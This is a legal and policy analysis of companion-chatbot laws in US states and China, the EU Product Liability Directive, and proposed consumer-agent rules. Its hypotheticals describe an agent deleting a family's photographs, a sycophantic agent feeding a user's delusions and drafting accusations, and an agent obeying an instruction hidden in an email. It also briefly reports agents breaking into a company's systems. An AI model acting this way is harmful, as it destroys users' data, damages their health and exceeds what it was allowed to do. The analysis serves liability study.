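The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines companion chatbots more broadly, as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice-activated speakers.

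The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot talk to users without a suicide-prevention protocol, which it must publish. When it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made, without identifying anyone. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

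In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with a much longer list, set out in the bill text on GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026). Operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. By default, a child's chatbot can't send push notifications or carry memories between conversations (with some exceptions to the memory rule from age 16), and the child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest or discouraging the child from talking to an adult.

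The operator must also assess and reduce the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Independent audits start by 2029, though companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. This seems to leave a six-month gap in which the old duties towards known minors will be gone and most of the new ones won't yet apply.

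### Other states and China

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and all twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a crisis protocol. The table draws mainly on *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) and adds China and the laws that New York and California have passed since.

| Law | In force | Products covered | What stands out |
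|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Chatbots that simulate a relationship in three listed ways | Reminder every three hours for users of any age |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Yearly reports from July 2027; injured users can sue |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Relationship chatbots | No exception for business uses |
| China | July 2026 | Human-like interaction services | Provider must step in when it detects addictive use |
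| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Almost any conversational AI | Twelve banned features for minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | As under SB 243 | Risk assessments, audits and time limits |
| Colorado | 2027 | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Age estimation; no posing as a doctor or lawyer |
| Connecticut | 2027 | As in Colorado | No offering minors a companion that could foreseeably cause listed harms |
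| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | As in Colorado | Extra protections for minors |
| Georgia | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | Escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Oregon | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | Further intervention, based on clinical practice, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | No extra protections for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Relationship chatbots | The chatbot may not claim to be human to anyone |

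New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, applies when the user is under 18. The New York Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans chatbots from implying a personal relationship with a minor, offering personal opinions, flattering the user or encouraging secrecy, among other things. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

China's internet regulator issued its rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must warn against excessive use and may not generate content that encourages dependence at the expense of real relationships, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The rules also ban training on sensitive conversations.

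Several companies withdrew features instead of supervising them. ByteDance closed the custom-character feature of Doubao, its chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, and Alibaba and Tencent made similar changes. Doubao's notice cited only a "product adjustment" and gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before ByteDance deleted them, according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). Some users objected that they were losing a long-standing companion. An analyst quoted in the article thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects, so the rules may not be the only cause. ByteDance kept a separate companion app and directed users to it, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*.

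### What it takes to detect a crisis

An operator has to run software over everything its users write to detect suicidal thoughts, because it can't know in advance which messages will express them. When the software flags a message, the chatbot shows a hotline number and the operator adds one to the count it reports to the state. No employee has to read the messages, and the count doesn't have to include names. A false alarm does little harm, since a novelist working on a sad chapter would only see a phone number she doesn't need. The operator can therefore make the software very sensitive, which it couldn't do if every alert sent the police to someone's home.

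Newer laws require more than a referral. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to escalate when someone shows repeated signs of crisis, so operators have to keep track of what a user wrote on earlier days. Under Adam's Law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will self-harm must notify the parent through a linked account or connect the child directly to a helpline. It may not notify the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. Once it has notified a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Notifying a parent over a false alarm would therefore reveal a teenager's private conversations and leave a lasting record.

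New York's Article 48, by contrast, bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Adam's Law makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, but the New York bill doesn't. If a 15-year-old in Buffalo mentions self-harm on Monday and again on Thursday, the chatbot may have to respond on Thursday as if the child had never mentioned it before. The operator could perhaps store the warning in a separate safety system, but it is unclear whether New York's attorney general would accept that.

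### Enforcement and evidence of effect

No enforcement action under New York's 2025 law or California's SB 243 appears to be public. Hochul wrote an open letter to AI companies when New York's law took effect, and Attorney General Letitia James said she wouldn't hesitate to hold them accountable, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

States have brought their cases under older laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and Nebraska also cites its children's design code, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Iowa, Idaho and Nebraska, three of the eight, have companion chatbot laws that don't take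 effect until 2027. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections into ChatGPT, and no court has ruled on the claims yet.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker under medical licensing law over "Emilie", a character that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. The company says disclaimers in every chat tell users that its characters are fictional.

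Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access and would acquire its users' private conversations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Unlike those voluntary limits, a legal duty would bind whichever company became the operator next.

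There is also no independent evidence that the laws have prevented harm. The closest is OpenAI's claim that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when reminded to (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). OpenAI didn't say how many would have stopped anyway, and taking a break doesn't show that anyone is safer.

California's yearly reports will help only a little. If an operator's hotline referrals rose from 20,000 to 50,000, the operator might have more users, more users in distress or better software. The count also won't include whether anyone called the hotline.

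### Free speech and access

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, says Article 48's vague language may violate the First Amendment (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). The bill bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, so an operator can't easily tell whether saying "great question" to a 14-year-old could cost it $25,000. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, also thinks it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

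The constitutional objection is weakest against the older duties. A notice that a chatbot isn't human states a fact about the product, and a crisis referral adds a phone number without restricting what the chatbot says. A ban on expressing opinions is much harder to defend if a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined, at that early stage, to hold that it does, and the case settled before an appeals court could decide. Adam's Law is also less vulnerable to the objection than Article 48, because it requires only "reasonable measures" and covers only praise that is excessive for the context.

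Tech:NYC also says Article 48 could cut minors off from tutoring, homework help, coding assistants and career platforms. The concern is fair, because the bill exempts research and efficiency tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant that a student uses for homework isn't exempt. The bill also bans implying an "authority figure role", a phrase that could describe a tutor.

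Supporters can answer that the law bans features and leaves companies free to offer a tutor that doesn't pretend to be a friend. Hochul's examples were chatbots that act as boyfriends and girlfriends. But operators can avoid the risk by excluding minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat before any law required it. OpenAI has built a version for teenagers and backs Adam's Law, which it says preserves their access to useful tools, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. That suggests a large company can comply without excluding teenagers, though a small one may find it cheaper to exclude them.

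### Whether a general assistant counts

Meta's Muse would probably fall outside New York's 2025 law. It remembers things about its user, but it doesn't obviously ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and Meta could argue that it designed and markets Muse for getting things done.

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it is harder to escape. Built In reads SB 243 as covering general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for personal conversations, while Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) says only that the line may not always be clear for multipurpose systems. If the parent talks to Muse about her divorce late at night, she is no longer using it "only" for productivity. The broader definitions in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are even more likely to include it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws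 around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

Article 48 covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and Muse fits that description. Meta allows only adults to use Muse, but it would still have to check ages in New York, because the features banned for minors include using personal matters from an earlier session. Muse does that whenever it remembers the school calendar. Asking for a date of birth wouldn't be enough, since the bill lets an operator rely on a user's own word only if she says she is a minor.

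If a small travel company built its agent on a rented model, the travel company would be the operator, and the model provider would have no duties under these laws unless it also offered its own chatbot. The laws are a poor fit for agents that users run themselves, such as OpenClaw, because the developers might count as making the agent available but couldn't detect a crisis in a conversation on someone's laptop. California's wording, "a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available", could be read to include an app store, though legislators probably didn't intend that.

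### From a crisis protocol to open-ended actions

Even if Muse counts as a companion chatbot, these laws mainly regulate what it says to its user. Meta would have to make sure the parent saw a hotline number if she told Muse that she couldn't go on, but the crisis protocol wouldn't apply if Muse booked her family's flights for the wrong week.

A suicide protocol works because legislators could identify the danger in advance, users often reveal it in what they write, and the same response suits nearly everyone. By contrast, the parent's request for flights contained no sign of trouble, and the right response depended on one school's holiday dates.

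Some of an agent's actions, such as paying a new recipient, sending a password to a stranger or deleting thousands of emails, are closer to the suicide case because they are dangers that a legislator could list and software could recognise. A law could copy California's form and bar companies from offering an agent that makes payments unless they maintain a protocol for holding any payment to a new recipient until the user confirms it. But a false alarm would do more harm here than showing someone an unneeded phone number. A delayed payment can mean a missed rent deadline, and frequent alarms would bring on permission fatigue, so the list of such actions would have to be short.

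The risk assessment in Adam's Law adapts better to dangers nobody has listed. Operators must consider harms including "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm", and must do so again before each substantial modification. If Meta opened Muse to 16-year-olds in California, and Muse counted as a companion chatbot, Meta would have to examine how they might lose money through it, such as through mistaken bookings. The assessment would still depend on what Meta itself could foresee, and the auditor would mainly report whether Meta had set up and followed suitable policies.

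Article 48 also voids any contract term that shifts liability for a violation to the user in exchange for access to the product. A similar clause in a law on agents would stop a provider from using its terms of service to shift its legal duties back to the household. The clause would help the family with the wrong tickets only if the booking broke some duty, and the companion laws give them little to rely on. Adam's Law lets a child sue for financial harm above $1,000, but only over duties such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on what the chatbot may say. A child cannot sue over a careless risk assessment, and an adult cannot sue under Adam's Law.

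## The EU Product Liability Directive and responsibility for software after sale

None of the companion chatbot laws would compensate a consumer whose agent bought tickets for the wrong week. Product liability law looks more promising, because it makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies this rule to software. Under the directive, a company that can still change its product after selling it stays responsible for much of what the product does, though no company is required to supervise an agent.

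### What the Directive covers

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and whether or not it is supplied as a subscription. Whoever develops the software is its manufacturer, and so is a company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. Meta would be the manufacturer of Muse. A travel company that sold an agent under its own brand would be the manufacturer of that agent, even if another firm had built all of it.

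A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Companies cannot claim, but an individual can claim without being the user. For example, a grandmother could claim if her grandson's agent wiped her hard drive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals distinguish safety from fitness for use, so an agent that is bad at finding cheap fares is not necessarily defective.

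The Directive covers death or personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) points out that it drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. A company can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms of service, and national law can't cap it.

### Where it is law

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products from after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covers only those from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

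Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries less than four months before the deadline, found that three had finished. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The table updates Reed Smith's survey only for Germany and Austria, so other countries may have made progress since.

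| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

These delays matter to claimants because a directive binds governments, so a person generally can't enforce it against a company until her country has passed a law implementing it. If the family lived in Dublin and Ireland missed the deadline, an Irish court would have to interpret existing Irish law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allowed. The family might also have a claim against the state for being late.

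In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too. It expects to report in late 2027, so consumers there can't rely on the change yet.

### Why control after sale matters

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it released the product. This makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls after sale. The new Directive keeps the defence but withdraws it if the defect has a cause within the manufacturer's control and that cause is software, a connected service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

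Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control when it supplies, authorises or consents to a component, an update or a modification. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, even if it never does. Meta would therefore control Muse for as long as it ran the service.

Suppose an agent is safe at launch, but an update six months later makes it as agreeable as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. If the agent then encouraged a user's delusions until she became ill, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

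The EU Product Liability Directive doesn't require companies to update their software. Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act places the duty to supply security updates in that Act. A company can therefore leave a fault unfixed without breaching the Directive, but it may have to pay for the resulting harm.

Courts must also take into account a product's ability to learn after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. If Muse learned from the parent's habits that she rarely kept old files, and then deleted something precious, Meta could hardly blame her for what Muse had learned.

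#### Not looking is no excuse

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control, the proof must also cover the whole period of control. The test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the manufacturer's own ignorance doesn't help it.

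This partly removes a perverse incentive in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, under which a provider that never checks for misuse may never have to act on it. Meta would gain nothing by leaving its logs unread if they would have shown that Muse was deleting the wrong files. Countries can also refuse to allow the defence. Finland has long done so and plans to continue, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps the defence for nearly all products.

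The Directive also gives companies some protection when they fix their products. Supplying a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Courts may consider a recall or other safety measure, but it doesn't create a presumption against the company.

### Evidence and presumptions

The parent could rarely prove on her own how an agent came to do something. If she brings a claim and presents enough facts to make it plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. This can include documents the company must first compile from its records, and the court can require them in a form she can understand. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets.

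German courts can go further and order disclosure from suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities that aren't part of the case, though these third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. So if the parent sued a travel company over its agent, she could ask for records from the company that made the model.

Several presumptions help as well. The court presumes a defect if:

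- the company fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could include a rule in the AI Act;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, for which the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

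The evidence rules may weaken supervision by giving companies a reason other than privacy to delete an agent's logs early. A company must disclose the evidence at its disposal, but if it deleted the log after 30 days, it may have nothing to hand over. The presumption for missing records clearly applies only if another law required the product to keep them, and no such law obviously covers an ordinary household agent. The claimant could still argue that the missing log made proof excessively difficult.

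A company that shows it needs evidence for its defence can also ask the court to order the claimant to disclose what she holds. If the agent works in her mailbox, this might include much of her mail.

### Three claims against the supplier

Suppose the family lives in Munich, and Meta launches Muse in Germany in 2027, so the German law applies.

#### The agent deletes family photographs

The parent asks Muse to free up space in her online storage. Muse permanently deletes 4,000 photographs of her children, and a data recovery firm charges €900 to restore most of them.

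This is the strongest of the three claims, because the Directive covers the destruction of private data and the cost of recovering it. If Muse permanently deleted someone's photographs during a routine tidy-up, a court might well consider that an obvious malfunction. Meta couldn't avoid liability with a general warning that Muse may delete things by mistake, because under the recitals, warnings aren't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

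The amount would probably be small. She can recover the €900, but national law decides whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the lost photographs. She would have no claim if she sold some of the pictures as a weekend photographer, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. It does cover physical property with mixed uses, such as a laptop she used for both work and family.

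If she had a free backup, or Meta restored the files at no cost, she might have no material loss. Meta could therefore avoid most of these claims by keeping deleted files for a month, which would be much cheaper than catching every mistaken deletion in advance.

#### The agent books the wrong week

If Muse relies on last year's email and buys non-refundable flights for €1,200, a claim for that loss under the Directive would probably fail, even if Meta admits that Muse misread the date.

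The parent has lost money, but her health, property and data are unharmed. Under the Directive's recitals, such pure economic loss shouldn't by itself trigger liability. She might argue that money is property, or that the tickets are now worthless, but the tickets still work for the week printed on them, and a court is unlikely to treat an unwanted purchase as damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that under the Directive, a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, a bank that leaves its agent's losses with the customer.

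She would have trouble proving a defect too. A calendar mistake makes Muse less useful, but it doesn't obviously make it less safe.

The parent would face the same objection if an agent sent her entire savings to the wrong account, because the exclusion has little to do with how much the family loses. But the Directive does cover financial losses that follow from covered damage. If Muse deleted the only copy of a receipt that she needed to claim €1,200 from her insurer, the lost payment would result from the destruction of data, and she could probably recover it from Meta.

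The Directive doesn't rule out other legal claims, so she could still sue for breach of contract. But its ban on excluding liability doesn't apply to that claim, so if Meta's contract put the risk of wrong bookings on her, she would have to rely on the ordinary rules on unfair terms.

#### The agent contributes to a psychological injury

The parent is going through a divorce and talks to Muse about it at night. Over four months, Muse agrees with her growing belief that her former husband is spying on her, searches her mailbox for proof and drafts accusing messages to his relatives. Her doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder and prescribes therapy.

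The Directive counts psychological harm as personal injury if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general health and could require treatment. Ordinary distress wouldn't qualify. In Germany, someone with a diagnosis could claim for therapy and lost income, and for suffering as far as German law allows.

Causation would be much harder to prove than with the photographs, because a divorce alone can cause an anxiety disorder. The court might presume causation if she showed it was likely, but Meta could respond with evidence of earlier illness and might ask for her medical records. Meta might also argue that she was harmed by information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument seems weak for an agent that searched her mail and wrote to her relatives, since the recitals list AI systems as software and exclude the content of files such as e-books.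 It would be stronger for a chatbot that gave one piece of bad advice.

No court has settled these points. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the German law published shortly before it took effect, predicts that the first rulings will determine when software faults lead to compensation.

### Who pays

#### When another company made the model

Nannini and colleagues note that the agent provider and the model provider may be separate companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault before she sues. A model built into an agent is a component, and if a defect in the model makes the agent defective, both companies are liable and she can claim the whole loss from either one.

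Suppose the travel company's agent deletes the photographs because of a flaw in its rented model. The parent might sue the travel company, which she knows, or the model provider, which can better afford to pay. Whichever company pays can try to recover the money from the other under national law. The model provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the travel company's instructions, for example because the agent had permission to delete files without asking.

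Each company therefore has a reason to keep records of what it contributed. The travel company also has a reason to ask about the model's known faults before renting it, since it will be responsible to customers for them.

Host platforms face much less liability. A marketplace such as an app store is liable only if it leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, provides the product, and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the consumer's request. A phone maker that merely allows other companies' agents to run hasn't consented to them in the Directive's sense. But a company that presents an agent as part of its phone can be liable for it, like the television maker in the recitals that remains liable for a video app it advertises with the set. If ZTE sold the Doubao phone in the EU, it could be liable alongside ByteDance.

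#### When the agent is free and open-source

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If the parent ran a copy of OpenClaw that volunteers had published, and it deleted her photographs, she would have no claim against them under it. This seems right, since the volunteers can't see her copy, stop it or make her install a fix.

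The exemption doesn't cover commercial activity, such as charging for the software or taking users' personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds a volunteer project into a paid agent is liable for the project's defects, but the volunteers aren't.

If the parent's copy used a commercial model over the internet, she might still claim against the model provider, but she would have to show that the model itself was defective. The provider would probably reply that she had given the model the power to delete files. Although the definition of a manufacturer includes people who make a product for their own use, she wouldn't be liable as one because she never supplied her copy to anyone or used it commercially.

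#### When the user approved the action

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant's fault contributed to the damage. If Muse asked "Permanently delete 4,000 photos?" and the parent tapped yes, Meta would argue that the parent's fault contributed to the loss.

Her approval doesn't necessarily defeat the claim, however. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes foreseeable behaviour resulting from a lack of concentration. Their example is a person operating machinery, but the point also applies to someone facing her tenth approval prompt of the day. She could cite Anthropic's experiment, in which testers rejected a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, as evidence that companies know people click through. A court might then find that a product protected only by an approval prompt lacked the safety people can expect. A clear warning that appeared rarely would help Meta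 much more than a routine one.

A third party's conduct doesn't reduce the company's liability if the product was also defective. If a criminal exploited a weakness in the agent by hiding an instruction in an email, and the agent deleted her files as a result, Meta couldn't deduct the criminal's share from what it owed her.

#### When an older agent gets an update

The old rules continue to apply to products released before 9 December 2026. They left it unclear whether software was a product, which was one reason for replacing them.

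An update that amounts to a substantial modification can bring an older agent under the new rules, because the agent then counts as newly released on the date of the change. Continuous learning can have the same effect. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a substantial modification must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create, change or increase a hazard.

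Correcting how an agent reads dates wouldn't meet this test, but an update that let a question-answering assistant delete files and send money probably would. However, a company that had included those functions in its first risk assessment could argue that it foresaw them, so under this clause companies benefit somewhat from describing their future plans broadly.

The Directive doesn't say whether a cloud agent launched in 2025 counts as a new product for someone who signs up in 2027. For agents that gain millions of users a year, this question may matter more than the test for updates.

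### Whether liability alone makes providers supervise

Under the Directive, a company can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful, so it has a reason to prevent harm whenever prevention costs less than compensation. It knows its product better than a regulator does and can choose the cheapest way to make it safer. The incentive to prevent harm lasts as long as the company controls the agent.

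Some businesses are already paying attention to the directive. The law firm Reed Smith advises its clients to assign responsibility for safety updates, document how they respond to vulnerabilities and review their insurance. Januschewsky, an Austrian developer about to start testing his own mail app, argues that the new liability matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. Reed Smith has services to sell and Januschewsky is a single developer, so neither example shows that companies will supervise better.

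The main weakness lies in what the Directive leaves out. Suppose an agent has a million users. In a year, one in 10,000 loses photographs worth €900 in recovery costs, and one in 100 loses €1,200 on a wrong booking. (These figures are invented.)

| | Users affected | Their total loss | Company's liability under the Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photographs | 100 | €90,000 | Up to €90,000 |
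| Wrong bookings | 10,000 | €12,000,000 | Probably nothing |

The company would bear less than 1% of its users' losses. If it could halve wrong bookings by spending €1 million a year on better checks, users would save €6 million and the company would save nothing under the Directive. It might still pay for the checks to keep its customers or to avoid contract claims.

The €90,000 is a maximum, since few people will go to court over €900, though the Directive allows others to claim on behalf of injured people, so a consumer association could combine the cases. A user so seriously injured that they could no longer work might claim hundreds of thousands of euros, and no cap would apply. Liability is therefore likely to make companies more careful about rare, severe harm than about frequent small losses.

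The Directive also doesn't compensate for privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves. The nanny applicant whom the agent ranked eleventh would need other laws to claim compensation, and so would the mother whose message about her son's operation ended up in a log.

Compensation also depends on whether the liable company can pay. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to. The German parliament has asked its government to examine compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers and a privately funded compensation scheme, though the request isn't binding. A small travel company could go bankrupt after one bad update, although the parent could still pursue the model provider if the model was at fault.

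#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The directive would have made it easier to sue under national rules that require fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused what its system did. Because the directive relied on national law, it could have covered discrimination, and financial loss where national law compensates for it.

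It would still have done little for the family with the wrong tickets. The parent would have had to show that Meta breached a duty of care, and no specific rule requires Meta to compare the date on a school's email with today's. The withdrawal mattered more for the nanny applicant, because discrimination law does impose duties, and an agent that ranks job applicants may well be high-risk. She could have used the disclosure rules to find out why the agent ranked her eleventh.

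In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the idea. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act offers households little help, since it gives users no right to compensation and places few duties on an agent that books flights.

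Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the development and testing of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive is a poor fit for pre-release incidents because it applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service. Companies also can't claim under the Directive, which excludes the AI company Hugging Face, the most obvious victim when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

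## Proposed laws for companies that supply agents to consumers

The EU's new liability rules would probably not entitle a family to compensation if its agent bought tickets for the wrong week. In 2026, politicians proposed three laws that deal with agents directly. The EU proposal would regulate how agents buy things for consumers. One US Senate bill would require agents to act in their users' interests, and another would punish companies whose agents hack into computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, thinks existing law is enough for now.

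| | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What follows a breach | A private user who runs her own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (EU) | The company that offers a buying agent to consumers | First use, a purchase that needs confirmation, or a conflict of interest | Fines of up to 6% of turnover; consumers can also sue | Owes nothing |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Agent providers, and large platforms that must admit agents | An agent's use of a large platform for its user | Removal from a federal registry; fines that count each affected user | Counts as a provider and must register |
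| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent | Criminal penalties, civil liability and court orders | Could be liable as an operator |
| The FTC's position (US) | Companies, under existing law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation and enforcement | Not a likely target |

### Article 26 of the EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter on digital markets. Article 26, in that chapter, covers software that makes contracts for consumers.

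The proposal calls such software an "automated system". According to the Irish law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the term means software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without requiring human intervention. The law firm Bristows, cited in CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says the definition doesn't rely on the AI Act's, so it may cover a simple program that reorders washing powder every month. A system still counts if its user approves every purchase, so Muse would count if Meta launched it in the EU.

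The duties fall on the trader that offers the system to consumers, whether that is Meta or a supermarket with its own shopping assistant. A model provider that only rents its model to a travel company would probably have no duties to consumers under Article 26. But if a court held the travel company liable for an unfair practice, Article 36 would let the company recover money from business partners whose conduct contributed to the practice.

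#### The choice on first use

When the parent first used Muse, Meta would have to make her choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some, or let Muse buy without asking. If she chose to confirm only some, she would set the conditions, such as a maximum price or an end date for the permission. Meta would have to send her a lasting record of her choice, for example by email, and let her change it at any time.

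Suppose she lets Muse buy anything under €200 without asking. The flights cost €1,200, so Muse would have to ask her. Before she confirmed, it would have to show her the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Those facts would presumably include the travel dates, but Muse wouldn't have to tell her that it took the dates from last year's email. Article 26 would give her a chance to notice the mistake, though people often approve prompts without reading them.

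#### When someone else pays the agent's company

Article 26(4)(b) applies whatever the user chose. If the agent's company is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. An agent whose company is funded by subscriptions rather than commissions may buy without this confirmation. The recitals mention sponsored suggestions. The law firm William Fry describes the rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification.

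This could matter a lot for Muse, because Meta reportedly plans to take a small fee on everything people buy through it. If the rule covered that fee, European users could not let Muse buy things without asking them first. But Bristows thinks it is unclear whether a commission that the seller pays only after the sale counts as payment "for proposing" the contract. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the rule by changing when the seller pays, unless the commission still created a conflict of interest.

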